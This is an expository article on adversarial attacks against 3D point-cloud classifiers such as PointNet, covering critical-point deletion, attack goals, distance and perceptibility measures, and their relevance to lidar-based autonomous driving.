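# Adversarial attacks on 3D point-cloud classifiers and what they mean for autonomous driving

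## Point clouds, PointNet and adversarial examples

A point cloud is an unordered set of points in three-dimensional space. Laser scanners and depth cameras produce point clouds, and self-driving cars, drones and robots use them to work out what is nearby and how far away it is. Since about 2016, neural networks have been able to classify point clouds without first converting them into images. A network takes in the coordinates of a thousand or so points and returns a label such as "car" or "chair". These networks score well on standard tests, but moving, adding or deleting a few points can often make them mislabel an object that a person would still recognise. An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered in this way, and an adversarial attack is a method for making one.

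Researchers first noticed adversarial examples in photographs. Naderi and Bajić (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on 3D Point Cloud Classification*, trace the problem to 2013 work by Christian Szegedy and colleagues, and give the example of a panda picture that a network labels a gibbon after a change too slight to see. Research on point clouds began in earnest in 2018. Researchers usually justify it on safety grounds, and *Beyond Defenses* (2026), a paper on making these classifiers sturdier, lists autonomous driving and robotics among the applications affected. Most of the experiments, though, alter coordinate files of single, clean objects, which are very different from street scenes, so separate evidence is needed to show how much the results carry over to driving.

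### Where the points come from

A computer stores a cloud of n points as a table with n rows and three columns. Each row holds one point's coordinates, so the order of the rows doesn't matter, unlike the order of the values in an image, which determines where each one appears in the picture. The number of possible row orders for 1,024 points has more than 2,600 digits, and a usable classifier has to return the same label for all of them because they describe the same object.

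Researchers get point clouds in two ways. One is to start from a CAD model, a 3D computer model of an object such as a chair, with a surface made of triangles. A program scatters points over the triangles in proportion to their area, then shifts and scales the cloud to fit inside a ball of radius 1. The points cover the whole surface evenly, including the underside of the chair's seat.

The other source is a real sensor such as a lidar, which sends out laser pulses and times their reflections. The delay gives the distance, which combines with the pulse's direction to give a point. A pulse normally comes back from the first surface it meets, so the sensor records only the side of an object that faces it. Distant objects get fewer points, and anything standing in between leaves gaps. Wicker and Kwiatkowska (2019) point out in *Robustness of 3D Deep Learning in an Adversarial Setting* that a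 recognition model will rarely get full information about an object; it gets a partly hidden view from one angle. A lidar cloud also contains the whole scene, so the object has to be cut out of it before a classifier can label it.

### How PointNet turns a set into a label

Earlier networks avoided the ordering problem by converting the points to another format. Some divided the space into small cubes (voxels) and marked which contained points; others rendered pictures of the object from many sides and classified those. *PointNet* (Qi, Su et al., 2016) proposed a network that works on the raw points, and most of the attack literature starts from it.

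A small auxiliary network first predicts a 3-by-3 matrix and applies it to all the coordinates to bring the object into a standard pose. Another small network then turns each point's three coordinates into 1,024 numbers, one per feature channel, with a second alignment step partway through, on 64 intermediate numbers. This network processes each point separately with the same weights, and at this stage it uses no information about the point's neighbours. Qi and colleagues plotted the locations that gave high values in each channel and found that different channels had high values in different regions of space.

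The next step is maximum pooling. For each channel, PointNet keeps the largest value that any point reaches and discards the rest. What remains is a single list of 1,024 numbers, however many points went in. An ordinary classifier of a few layers turns that list into one score per class, and the highest score decides the label. In a formula:

f(X) = γ( max over x in X of h(x) )

Here X is the point cloud, h is the shared per-point network, and γ is the final classifier. The maximum applies to each channel separately. Because a maximum doesn't depend on the order of its inputs, shuffling the rows of X cannot change the output.

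Averaging would also make the result independent of the order of the points, as would sorting the rows first. Qi and colleagues tested these options on a standard set of 40 object classes. A plain network reached 24.2% accuracy on the unsorted table and 45.0% on the sorted one. Accuracy stayed low with sorting because no ordering of points in several dimensions keeps near neighbours near each other in the list, so a tiny shift can move a point to a distant row. A recurrent network, which processes the points one after another, reached 78.5%. Average pooling reached 83.8%, and maximum pooling reached 87.1%, or 89.2% with both alignment steps.

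A toy example with four points and three channels makes the mechanism easy to check. The numbers are features output by the per-point network, not coordinates.

| Point | Channel 1 | Channel 2 | Channel 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| p1 | **0.9** | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| p2 | 0.3 | **0.8** | 0.1 |
| p3 | 0.2 | 0.4 | **0.7** |
| p4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Pooled feature | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 |

The classifier receives only the pooled feature, (0.9, 0.8, 0.7). Points p1, p2 and p3 each supply a maximum, which makes them critical points. Point p4 comes second in every channel, so deleting it doesn't change the pooled feature. Adding a fifth point with features (0.6, 0.6, 0.6) has no effect either, because it is below the pooled value in every channel. Deleting p1 lowers the pooled feature to (0.5, 0.8, 0.7) and makes p4 critical in its place. Adding a point with 1.4 in the first channel would raise the first pooled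 value to 1.4.

### Random damage and chosen damage

Qi and colleagues state the harmless case in this example as a general theorem. Every cloud has a critical set and a larger "upper-bound shape", which includes every location where an extra point would not change any of the maxima. Any cloud that contains the critical set and stays within the upper-bound shape produces exactly the same output as the original. The critical set has at most as many points as there are channels, because one point is enough to supply each channel's maximum.

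They argued from this that PointNet is robust to missing and noisy points, and their tests support this. Deleting half the points at random lowered accuracy by 3.8 percentage points, or by 2.4 when the remaining points were evenly spread. The accuracy of VoxNet, a voxel network, fell from 86.3% to 46.0% when half the points were removed. PointNet's accuracy also stayed above 80% when stray points scattered through the ball made up a fifth of its input, if it had been trained with stray points.

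Clustered outliers do far more harm than scattered ones, even with no attacker involved. In *Robust Pooling through the Data Mode* (2021), 200 clustered outliers reduced the accuracy of a classifier with maximum pooling from 87% to 61% on the same 40 classes.

The theorem is correct, but it covers only edits that leave every maximum unchanged. It does not limit how far the scores can move once a maximum changes. Qi and colleagues add that the per-point network is continuous, so a small enough shift of a point has a small effect, but continuity alone does not determine how small the shift must be. An attacker can also use the critical set to choose which points to target.

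Wicker and Kwiatkowska made that argument and tested it. They retrained PointNet on the 40 classes and took 200 test objects. They deleted points either at random or by searching the critical points for deletions that lowered the network's confidence in the right class, with a limit of five seconds per object. Accuracy fell from 82.5% to 78.2% when half of the points were deleted at random, which matches the original paper's finding, and to 4.1% when half were deleted by search. In one case, the network classified a man in a winter coat and hat as a plant after 32 of 2,048 points were deleted. The gap was smaller but still wide for clouds cut from real car lidar recordings, where accuracy fell from 73.0% to 72.0% with half of the points deleted at random and to 37.5% with half deleted by search.

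The two results are compatible because random deletion measures only the typical case. In these experiments roughly a quarter of an object's points were critical, so most random deletions hit points that do not matter. When one does hit a critical point, a neighbour on the same surface will often have nearly the same value in that channel and replace it. But a cloud of 2,048 points has 2 to the power 2,048 subsets, and many of them could be damaging without ever appearing in a random test. An attacker searches for these damaging subsets and needs to find only one.

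Membership in the critical set is, however, a crude measure of a point's importance. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *PointCloud Saliency Maps*, deleted 200 of 1,024 points. Accuracy was 87.7% when they chose the points at random, 58.1% when they made the best selection they could from the critical set, and 44.3% when they used a score that estimates each point's effect on the classification error. Dovrat, Lang and Avidan (2018), in *Learning to Sample*, removed the entire critical set, on average 429 of 1,024 points. Accuracy fell only from 89.2% to 87.7%, and they concluded that "the critical set is not that critical".

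That seems to contradict Wicker and Kwiatkowska, who removed points from the same set and sharply reduced the classifier's accuracy. The results probably differ because of how the points were picked. When every critical point is removed at once, the highest-scoring remaining point takes over in each channel, and on a densely sampled surface these replacements describe much the same shape. A search that keeps only the deletions that hurt the correct class, and recomputes the critical set as it goes, pushes the pooled feature steadily in one direction. If so, the classifier is vulnerable less because critical points exist than because an attacker can use the network's output to choose among edits.

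### Attackers' goals and knowledge

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2019) give the usual formal definition in *Adversarial Attack and Defense on Point Sets*. An altered cloud X′ is an adversarial example for the original X if the network assigns the two clouds different top classes and the distance between them is below a budget ε. Without this budget, replacing a chair with a car would count as a successful attack.

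This definition describes an untargeted attack, which accepts any wrong class. A targeted attack aims for one class, t, chosen in advance. *Generating 3D Adversarial Point Clouds* (Xiang, Qi and Li, 2018), which set the pattern for much of the later work, treats a targeted attack as a search for the cloud closest to the original that the network assigns to t. Xiang, Qi and Li ran only targeted attacks because they considered untargeted ones easier.

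The reason is visible in the logits, the raw class scores that the last layer produces before the softmax function turns them into probabilities. Suppose a cloud of a car gets logits of 6.0 for car, 3.5 for sofa and 1.0 for plant. An untargeted attack only has to close the gap of 2.5 between car and sofa, while an attack targeting plant has to close a gap of 5.0 and also raise plant above sofa. Attack programs generally work on these gaps because they shrink gradually as points move, whereas the label changes all at once.

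Attackers also differ in what they know. A white-box attacker has the model itself and can compute its gradients, which measure how much each logit would change if one coordinate of a point shifted slightly. The gradients give the attacker a direction in which to push every point. A black-box attacker has no gradients. Some black-box attackers can submit clouds and see the model's answers; others can only build an example on a model of their own and hope that it transfers, meaning that it also fools the target model. Naderi and Bajić call cases of partial knowledge grey-box. They note that most published attacks are white-box, although attackers in practice are much less likely to have that kind of access.

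Wicker and Kwiatkowska prove that an attacker without access to PointNet's gradients can still find the critical points by removing one point at a time and checking whether the output changes, as long as no weight after the pooling step is zero. On the lidar clouds, their black-box search did exactly as much damage as the white-box version but took about 24 seconds per object instead of 5.

Researchers usually measure an attack by its success rate, the share of attempts that produce the intended error. Rates from different papers are hard to compare because the attempts differ. Xiang and colleagues took 25 objects from each of the ten largest classes and tried to make the network misclassify each object as each of the other nine classes, for a total of 2,250 attempts. Zhang and colleagues report the accuracy that remains after an untargeted attack. In one setting, it fell from 89.2% to 9.25%,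 so the attack caused errors on about 90% of the objects that the network had previously classified correctly.

Attack success rates also depend on the choice of classes. Liu, Yu and Su (2019), in *Extending Adversarial Attacks and Defenses to Deep 3D Point Cloud Classifiers*, observe that some of the 40 usual classes, such as chair and stool, are hard to tell apart even for people. They picked 16 classes that are easier to distinguish and repeated their untargeted attacks on PointNet. Their most successful attack worked on 90.1% of objects with all 40 classes and on 74.2% with the 16. Some of the success reported in this literature therefore comes from confusing similar objects, which is much less serious than misclassifying a pedestrian as a plant.

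### How point sets differ from images

Attack methods for photographs were well developed by 2018, and Xiang and colleagues give three reasons why they do not simply carry over.

An image is a fixed grid of brightness values, and the standard attack changes those values slightly. A raw point cloud has no grid, only the positions of its points, so every edit changes its shape.

An attacker can also add new points anywhere in space, which isn't possible with pixels in an image of fixed size. There are far too many possible positions to search without a starting point, so Xiang and colleagues start from critical points.

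The last difference is how researchers measure the size of a change. For images, they subtract the altered picture from the original pixel by pixel and summarise the differences in one number, a norm, which they keep small. With point clouds, the number of points can vary. If the altered cloud has 1,060 points and the original has 1,024, the extra 36 have no counterparts in the original. Even when the clouds are the same size, swapping two rows of the table leaves the cloud unchanged but makes the row-by-row difference nonzero. A norm still works if the attacker only moves points and keeps track of which is which. Every other case needs a distance between sets.

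*Rethinking Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Point Clouds from a Compact Subspace Perspective* (2026) sorts existing methods by what they do to the points. A perturbation attack moves points without changing their number, a generation attack adds new ones, and a deletion attack removes some. Researchers have paid the most attention to perturbation attacks. Xiang and colleagues chose not to delete points, so that the remaining ones would still cover the object's surface.

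### Test sets and later networks

These experiments use ModelNet40, a set of 12,311 CAD models in 40 classes, with 9,843 models for training and 2,468 for testing. The models have no hidden sides or noisy surfaces. Researchers commonly sample 1,024 points from each model and scale them to a unit ball, a practice that goes back to the PointNet paper. The classes, which include airplanes, cars, vases and toilets, vary greatly in size, so Xiang and colleagues used only the ten largest.

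ScanObjectNN partly fills that gap with scans of 2,902 real objects in 15 classes. The scans contain noise and have missing parts, which makes the test more realistic, though it is less widely used. Neither dataset resembles traffic, so researchers who need traffic data use driving recordings such as KITTI. Wicker and Kwiatkowska extracted 5,000 lidar clouds of cars, trucks and other objects from KITTI, keeping only those dense enough to recognise easily.

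Habit has kept the original pairing alive. *Topo-ADV* (2026), which introduces an attack on a shape's topology (its loops, holes and separate pieces), still shows as its opening example a ModelNet40 airplane that PointNet takes for a piano. Even so, a result on PointNet alone now says little about newer classifiers, and papers usually report several. Four names recur:

- PointNet++ applies small PointNets to local neighbourhoods, then to groups of neighbourhoods, so that its features describe local shape as well as position.
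- DGCNN links each point to its nearest neighbours in a graph, computes features on the links, and rebuilds the graph from layer to layer.
- PCT, the Point Cloud Transformer of 2021, uses self-attention, in which the features of each point draw on those of all the others.
- PointMamba, from 2024, lines the points up along space-filling curves and runs the sequence through a state-space model, a relative of the recurrent network whose cost grows only in proportion to length.

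In all four, a feature depends on several points at once. Zheng and colleagues note that the critical-set theory holds only where a single point determines each pooled feature, so the toy example applies to PointNet but not to these four. The vulnerability still extends beyond PointNet. When Liu and colleagues ran the same untargeted attack against PointNet++ on all 40 classes, it succeeded on 96.4% of objects, compared with 90.1% for PointNet.

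## Measuring how visible a change to a point cloud is

An adversarial example has to stay within a set distance of the original cloud, so the choice of distance measure determines which changes count as small. Attack programs usually minimise the sum of two terms, one that falls as the network's output moves towards a wrong class and one that grows with the distance from the original. Papers often report the same distance as evidence that a person would not notice the change.

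Xiang and colleagues formulated six measures of how visible a change is: the Lp norm (a family that includes L2 and L-infinity), Hausdorff distance, Chamfer distance, the number of points added, the farthest distance within an added cluster, and the number of clusters. Later papers added measures of the surface the points represent. All are easy to compute, but each fails to capture some kind of change that would be obvious in a picture.

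### Norms and matched points

The L2 norm pairs every original point x with its moved version x′ and combines the distances between them:

L2 = √( sum over all pairs of ‖x − x′‖² )

Here ‖x − x′‖ is the ordinary straight-line distance. The L-infinity norm is the largest change in any single coordinate of any point. L2 limits the total amount of movement, whether it is concentrated in one point or spread across all of them. L-infinity limits the largest change but not the number of points that move, so it permits an attack that roughens the whole surface. Neither norm accounts for the surface. Sliding a point along a tabletop leaves the table's shape intact, while lifting it the same distance creates a spike, but both moves can get the same score.

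A cap on movement can also be too loose to keep a change hard to see. *Topo-ADV* limits each point's movement to 0.55 and presents this as a bound on the attack's "visual footprint", but in a cloud scaled to fit a ball of radius 1, 0.55 is more than half the distance from the centre to the edge.

Norms also require each point to be matched with its counterpart in the changed cloud. For instance, swapping the rows of two points that lie 1 unit apart gives an L2 norm of √(1² + 1²) ≈ 1.41, even though the cloud is identical and the norm should be 0.

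### Distances between sets

Chamfer and Hausdorff distance avoid the pairing problem by looking up, for each point of the altered cloud, the nearest point of the original. Chamfer averages these nearest distances, and Hausdorff takes the largest. With X for the original, X′ for the altered cloud and n′ for the number of points in X′, Xiang and colleagues define them as follows:

Chamfer = (1/n′) × sum over y in X′ of ( min over x in X of ‖y − x‖² )

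Hausdorff = max over y in X′ of ( min over x in X of ‖y − x‖² )

Chamfer distance averages the deviations across the cloud, so one stray point barely changes it. Hausdorff distance is the largest deviation, so it captures the stray point but doesn't measure how much the rest of the cloud changed.

Both formulas measure only from the altered cloud to the original. If an attacker deletes a chair's leg, every remaining point still coincides with an original point, so both distances are zero. Xiang and colleagues left out the reverse direction because their generation attacks keep all the original points. Both distances can also be too strict, because rotating an object by a few degrees moves its points and raises both distances without changing its shape.

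Xiang and colleagues ran the same point-adding attack on PointNet with the Hausdorff distance and with the Chamfer distance. The Hausdorff version added 88 points on average and the Chamfer version 51, but the Chamfer version left more obvious outliers, meaning points that stand clear of the surface. This follows from the formulas. Once one added point is a certain distance from the surface, the others can be equally far away without increasing the Hausdorff distance. Every point that leaves the surface increases the Chamfer distance, but a single distant point adds little if the rest stay close. Xiang and colleagues suggest combining the two distances.

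To count the added points, they used a threshold T of 0.01:

Count = number of points y in X′ whose nearest original point is more than T away

The number of points an attack adds doesn't reflect how far they are from the surface, so a point 0.02 away counts the same as one 0.5 away. The count also changes only in whole steps, so a gradient-based search can't minimize it directly, and Xiang and colleagues only report it.

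The last two of their measures apply to attacks that add points in clumps. The farthest distance in a cluster S is the largest gap between any two of its points:

Farthest distance = max over x, y in S of ‖x − y‖

The farthest distance is the largest distance between any two points in an added cluster, so keeping it small makes the cluster compact. It does not depend on where the cluster is, so a compact cluster floating well away from the object would also score low. Xiang and colleagues therefore add a Chamfer term to pull the cluster towards the object's surface. They also cap the number of clusters at three, which limits how many foreign objects a viewer could find but not how large each one is. The farthest distance averaged 0.54 with one cluster, more than a quarter of the diameter of the unit ball containing the object, and 0.18 with three.

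### One large move or a thousand small ones

Two changes to a cloud of 1,000 points show how differently these measures treat the same amount of movement. In case A, one point moves 0.5 straight off the surface and the other 999 do not move. In case B, every point moves 0.0158. For a car about 4.5 metres long, scaled to fit the ball, the stray point in case A is more than a metre from the bodywork, while each point in case B shifts by about 4 centimetres.

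| Measure | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| L2 norm | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Chamfer, one-sided, squared | 0.00025 | 0.00025 |
| Chamfer, one-sided, unsquared | 0.0005 | 0.0158 |
| Hausdorff, squared | 0.25 | 0.00025 |
| Hausdorff, unsquared | 0.5 | 0.0158 |

Suppose change A moves one point by 0.5, and change B moves a thousand points by about 0.0158 each. The L2 norm and the squared Chamfer distance are the same for both changes. The squared Hausdorff distance is a thousand times larger for A. The unsquared Chamfer distance is about 32 times larger for B, because the thousand small moves add up to 15.8, while the single large move is only 0.5.

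The figures are calculated on the assumption that each moved point is still closest to its own starting position. The squared Chamfer distance is then the squared L2 norm divided by the number of points, so the two measures rise and fall together. The assumption is reasonable for a point that rises from a flat or outward-curving surface. It fails when a point slides along the surface or lands near another part of the object, as when a point from a chair's seat moves up against the backrest. Then the L2 norm still measures the full movement, but the Chamfer distance may be close to zero.

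The measures also disagree about how visible real attacks are. Kim, Hua and colleagues (2020), in *Minimal Adversarial Examples for Deep Learning on 3D Point Clouds*, looked for attacks on PointNet that alter as few points as possible. Their method moved 36 of 1,024 points on average, while a comparison method that moved randomly selected points needed 413. The 36-point attack's Chamfer distance was about a fifth of the other's (0.000155 against 0.000747), but its Hausdorff distance was more than seven times as large (0.0188 against 0.0025). The 36-point attack is also less visible by the number of points moved, but no calculation can settle which attack a person would find harder to see.

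Case B also covers changes that look different but get the same score on every measure in the table. If all the points move outwards together, a round object grows by about 1.6% and looks the same as before. If a random half of them move inwards and the rest move outwards, the surface becomes rough.

### One name, several formulas

Papers that use the name "Chamfer distance" differ in whether they square the distances and in how they combine the measurements from each cloud to the other. *Geometry-Aware Generation of Adversarial Point Clouds* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2019), which introduced the GeoA3 attack, adds the average squared distances in the two directions. Kim and colleagues leave the distances unsquared and use the larger of the two results. *Local Aggressive Adversarial Attacks on 3D Point Cloud* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2021) also leaves them unsquared, but adds the two results.

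Applying all four formulas to the two cases requires two more assumptions. In case A, the stray point's original position is 0.05 from the nearest remaining point. In case B, the closest point in the altered cloud to each original point is that point's own moved version.

| Source of the formula | Chamfer distance | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xiang and colleagues | squared, altered to original only | 0.00025 | 0.00025 |
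| Wen and colleagues | squared, sum of both directions | 0.00025 | 0.0005 |
| Kim and colleagues | unsquared, larger of the two directions | 0.0005 | 0.0158 |
| Sun and colleagues | unsquared, sum of both directions | 0.00055 | 0.0316 |

In case B, the four formulas give the same altered cloud scores ranging from 0.00025 to 0.0316, a factor of more than 120. In case A, the scores differ by little more than a factor of two. Because the factor depends on how the movement is spread over the points, a reader cannot convert one score into another afterward.

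Other measures vary in the same way. Xiang and colleagues and Wen and colleagues square the Hausdorff distance, and the other two papers do not. Only Kim and colleagues measure it in both directions. Sun and colleagues use "L2 distance" to mean the sum of the distances between matched points, which is 0.5 in case A and 15.8 in case B. The usual L2 norm is 0.5 in both cases. Scaling also differs between papers. Kim and colleagues fit their ModelNet40 objects into a unit cube, while Xiang and colleagues and Wen and colleagues use a unit ball. If the cube has sides of length 1, a long object can be about twice as large in the ball, which doubles unsquared distances and quadruples squared ones.

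Papers nevertheless print such scores side by side. *Topo-ADV* reports a Chamfer distance of 0.0024 for its own attack and 0.32 for an earlier one called CFG, and treats the gap as a substantial improvement. It gives no formula for the CFG figure. The two attacks' Hausdorff distances, 0.23 and 0.36, are much closer, so a difference in formula or scale could account for much of the gap between the Chamfer distances.

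A second table in *Topo-ADV* raises the same doubt. It compares attacks by a "uniform" score, which is low when points are evenly spaced over the surface. Ten earlier attacks on PointNet score between 0.288 and 0.381, and *Topo-ADV* scores 0.012. The ten earlier scores are identical to those published two years before in *Hide in Thicket* (Lou, Jia and colleagues, 2024). The new score comes from a different group's experiments, so the 24-fold gap could just as easily be due to a difference between two programs as to a better attack.

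Scores can be compared safely when the same program computes all of them on clouds with the same scaling and number of points. Kim and colleagues' comparison of 36 moved points with 413 meets this condition, but tables that combine scores from several papers usually do not.

### Measures of the surface

People see a point cloud as a surface, so they notice stray or uneven points even when the average distance between the original and altered clouds is tiny. Several measures therefore compare each point with its neighbours.

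The nearest-neighbour or KNN distance, which Tsai and colleagues introduced to suppress outliers, starts from the average squared distance d between a point and its k nearest neighbours in the altered cloud. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Eidos*, give this version:

KNN = (1/n) × sum of d over the points where d > μ + γσ

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the distances, and γ sets how unusual a point must be before it counts. The measure detects isolated points such as the one in case A. But it uses only the altered cloud, so a compact cloud of the wrong shape scores well, as does a clump of more than k points that has moved away from the object. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues regard it as a test of whether a cloud looks natural, not of whether it differs from the original. In Lou and colleagues' comparison of ten attacks on PointNet, the attack built around this measure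 had the best KNN score and the second-worst score for even spacing.

Curvature consistency, from Wen and colleagues, compares the local bending of the surface before and after the attack. For a point p with k neighbours q, and with n as the unit vector perpendicular to the surface at p (the normal), they compute

κ(p) = (1/k) × sum over neighbours q of | ⟨(q − p)/‖q − p‖, n⟩ |

The angle brackets stand for the inner product, which is 0 when a neighbour lies exactly sideways from p and 1 when it lies straight above or below. On a flat patch κ is therefore 0. The penalty averages the squared change over the altered cloud:

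Curvature consistency = (1/n′) × sum over y in X′ of ( κ′(y) − κ(x) )²

where x is the original point nearest to y, and κ′ is the same quantity computed in the altered cloud.

Curvature consistency separates the two versions of case B. Suppose the surface is flat and each point's neighbours are about 0.05 away. If all the points rise together, κ stays at 0 and the penalty is 0. If half go up and half go down, neighbours that moved in opposite directions give an inner product of about 0.53, κ averages about 0.27, and the penalty is about 0.07. In case A, κ rises almost to 1 at the stray point, but the average over 1,000 points is only 0.001. The penalty for the rough surface is therefore about 70 times the penalty for a single spike. A spike of 0.5 and one of 5 also get nearly the same penalty, because κ cannot exceed 1. Wen and colleagues combine curvature consistency with Chamfer and Hausdorff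 distance in their attack, and Hausdorff distance does increase with the size of the spike. The curvature term does not penalise smooth changes of shape, such as a bottle that grows gradually wider.

For scoring finished clouds, Wen and colleagues use a different formula, the geometric regularity score. It fits a plane T to the neighbourhood of each point p, measures how far the neighbours lie from that plane, and keeps the worst result:

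R = max over p in X′ of (1/k) × sum over neighbours q of (distance from q to T)

A low score means that the cloud is locally flat everywhere. The attack proposed alongside R scored 0.097 on PointNet, against 0.177 for the method of Xiang and colleagues. Like the KNN measure, R doesn't compare the cloud with the original, so a potted plant scores badly even when unmodified. Because R takes a maximum, it also depends on a single neighbourhood. Once a stray point's distance from the surface exceeds the spread of its neighbours, the best-fitting plane tilts to pass through both the point and the surface below it, and moving the point further away then hardly raises the score.

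More recent attacks are based on different ideas of what should stay the same. *PWAVEP* (2026) lists moving points smoothly along the surface, preserving the overall shape, and hiding changes where curvature varies sharply. The last idea comes from Lou and colleagues, who argue that people know what a smooth surface should look like but have no firm expectation of a complicated one. Their curvature standard deviation distance (CSD) is the L2 norm of the change in how much κ varies around each point, so it rises when a change makes a smooth area irregular. They call the claim about human vision an intuition and support it with pictures, not a test on people.

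An attack that does well on one of these measures can do badly on the rest. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues attacked PointNet on 1,000 clouds, minimising a different measure in each run. Every run fooled the network on every cloud, so the runs' scores on these measures can be compared.

| Measure minimised | L2 | Chamfer | Hausdorff | Curvature consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | 0.071 | 0.000061 | 0.0141 | 0.0012 |
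| Chamfer | 0.507 | 0.000037 | 0.0093 | 0.0016 |
| Hausdorff | 0.576 | 0.000158 | 0.0026 | 0.0035 |
| Curvature consistency | 0.726 | 0.000347 | 0.0507 | 0.0020 |

Minimising Hausdorff distance gave the worst curvature score, and minimising curvature change gave a Hausdorff distance almost 20 times the lowest one. Minimising curvature change did not even give the best curvature score, which suggests that curvature change is hard to optimise. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues conclude that results based on a single definition of imperceptibility often don't match what people fail to notice, and they optimise several measures together. This produces a compromise between the measures, which may or may not look better to people.

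### What people notice

Wen and colleagues argue that methods borrowed from photographs work poorly here because a point cloud has no texture or shading to hide a change. Faint noise in a photograph is lost among the existing patterns, whereas viewers judge a point cloud's shape mainly from depth and outline, and a stray point breaks the outline. Wen and colleagues cite perception research in which contours mattered most for identifying a surface, while texture, shading and motion helped only a little. They also cite a finding that gallery visitors prefer gentle curves to sharp points, but this is weaker support because it concerns taste rather than detection.

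They then tested their attack, GeoA3, on people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each trial showed snapshots of an original cloud and two altered versions, one from GeoA3 and one from the attack of Xiang and colleagues, which limits only the L2 norm. Both altered versions fooled PointNet. Participants saw them in random order, chose the one that looked more like the original, and could complete at most 30 trials each. Over 1,500 trials, the 128 participants chose the GeoA3 version 82.06% of the time.

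Guessing would give about 50%, so people clearly preferred the clouds with the surface constraints. Curvature may not be the only reason, because GeoA3 also penalises Chamfer and Hausdorff distance. Wen and colleagues' regularity score worsened from 0.097 to 0.106 when they removed the curvature term, and to 0.159 when they removed the Hausdorff term instead. By that score, at least, most of the benefit came from the Hausdorff term, which penalises the worst outlier.

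The study also does not show that anyone failed to notice the change. Participants had to choose which of two altered clouds looked more like the original, even if both looked visibly different from it. A detection test would mix in unaltered clouds and ask people to pick out the altered ones. If they did no better than guessing, the change would be imperceptible under those viewing conditions. That result would still apply only to still pictures, because someone who could rotate the cloud might spot a point that a single view hides.

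Later papers disagree about how visible GeoA3's changes are. *Imperceptible Transfer Attack and Defense on 3D Point Cloud Classification* (2021) finds that the attack disturbs the local spacing of points in almost all of the difficult cases it shows, in ways that people easily notice. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues also criticise the uneven spacing. Lou and colleagues' attack hides its changes in complicated regions, but *Rethinking Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks on Point Cloud Classification* (2025) describes its deformations as still visible. These judgements all come from researchers looking at example pictures in papers that propose rival attacks, so they are weak evidence in either direction.

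The CSD measure also fails to reproduce the result of the one direct human comparison, in which people chose GeoA3 over the attack of Xiang and colleagues 82% of the time. When Lou and colleagues tested both attacks on PointNet with ModelNet40, Xiang and colleagues' attack had a CSD of 0.95 and GeoA3 had a CSD of 1.71, which would make GeoA3 the more visible of the two. This is not a strict contradiction, because the two experiments used different settings and Lou and colleagues ran untargeted attacks. Still, a measure meant to reflect human vision should pass such a test before researchers rely on it.

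A newer study with human participants looked at backdoor attacks, in which someone plants altered examples in the training data so that the finished model misclassifies any cloud with the same alteration. *Imperceptible and Robust Backdoor Attack in 3D Point Cloud* (2022) showed 20 people a mix of altered and clean clouds and asked them to rate from 1 to 5 how likely it was that each cloud had been modified. One alteration, an added ball of points, scored between 4.8 and 4.9 on three datasets, so almost everyone noticed it. The other two were a rotation of the whole object and the paper's own method, a smooth local distortion.

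| Dataset | Human score, rotation | Human score, distortion | Chamfer × 100, rotation | Chamfer × 100, distortion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelNet10 | 2.8 | 2.2 | 0.12 | 0.47 |
| ModelNet40 | 1.9 | 2.4 | 0.13 | 0.52 |
| ShapeNetPart | 1.7 | 1.4 | 0.14 | 0.12 |

The ball had the largest Chamfer distance on every dataset, and people also rated it the most suspicious. The two measures ranked the other two alterations in the same order on ModelNet40 and ShapeNetPart, but on ModelNet10 people found the distortion less suspicious than the other alteration, although its Chamfer distance was about four times as large. With only 20 participants, differences of half a point may be due to chance. The design is closer to a detection test than the Mechanical Turk study was, but the paper reports no average score for the clean clouds, so a reader cannot tell whether a score of 2.2 means that people noticed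 something or is what they give any cloud.

Compression research has much larger rating studies, because engineers need to know how far they can shrink a 3D recording before viewers object. The usual measures are the distance from each point to its nearest counterpart and the distance to the surface plane at that counterpart. *Improving PSNR-based Quality Metrics Performance For Point Cloud Geometry* (2020) notes that MPEG, the video standards group, adopted both. Researchers judge such measures by how well they predict average viewer ratings. *Point Cloud Quality Assessment* (2020) kept ratings from 210 people, at least 16 for each distorted cloud, and used them to develop a learned measure that needs no original for comparison. *Which One is Better* (2021) found that viewers easily recognise errors in geometry and that existing measures often don't match their ratings.

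Javaheri, Brites and colleagues (2020) found in *A generalized Hausdorff distance based quality metric for point cloud geometry* that the standard Hausdorff distance predicts viewers' ratings poorly. They predicted ratings better by sorting the distances from each point to the nearest point in the other cloud and using the one at a chosen rank instead of the maximum. This version also outperformed the MPEG measures.

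An attacker could exploit that improvement. Suppose a measure takes the 990th of 1,000 sorted distances. The attacker can then move ten points any distance without raising the score, and case A scores zero. An attack that minimises the measure will take advantage of this, whereas compression errors aren't chosen to lower the score. Compression studies also show viewers dense, often coloured clouds with points drawn large enough to close the gaps, while most attacks alter about a thousand bare points. A perceptual measure for adversarial clouds would need ratings of clouds that an attacker had already optimised against it, and none of the attack papers discussed here reports such ratings.

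### Point clouds that no person looks at

A self-driving car's software processes lidar data continuously, and nobody checks the points for spikes. Requiring changes to be imperceptible to humans made sense for photographs, which a person might view, but it is not obviously necessary here, because an attack that any viewer would spot could still work.

Even if nobody views the point cloud, the distance budget still has to ensure that the network's answer is really wrong, since a chair bent far enough may no longer count as a chair. For this purpose, people need only name the object correctly, which is a weaker condition than failing to notice any change. Asking participants to name the altered objects would test this directly, but neither the Mechanical Turk study nor the backdoor study did so.

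For most lidar data, whether another program can detect a change matters more than whether a person can. Wen and colleagues measured this kind of visibility by applying statistical outlier removal before the classifier. When the filter dropped 1% of the points, the success rate of the attack by Xiang and colleagues fell from 100% to 1.4%, while GeoA3 still succeeded in 83.5% of cases. When it dropped 10%, GeoA3's rate fell to 31.6%. In this experiment, the attack whose clouds people preferred also withstood the filter better, since people notice isolated points and the filter removes them. Human judgment and the filter need not agree in general, because the filter has no access to the original shape and would pass a smooth dent that a person might notice at once.

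People do look at point clouds at some stages, such as when they check training data, and the backdoor study is relevant there. When an attack uses a physical object, passers-by see the object itself, with its colour, texture and shading. A low Chamfer distance between two sets of coordinates does not mean that a strange shape on a car roof would look ordinary from the pavement.

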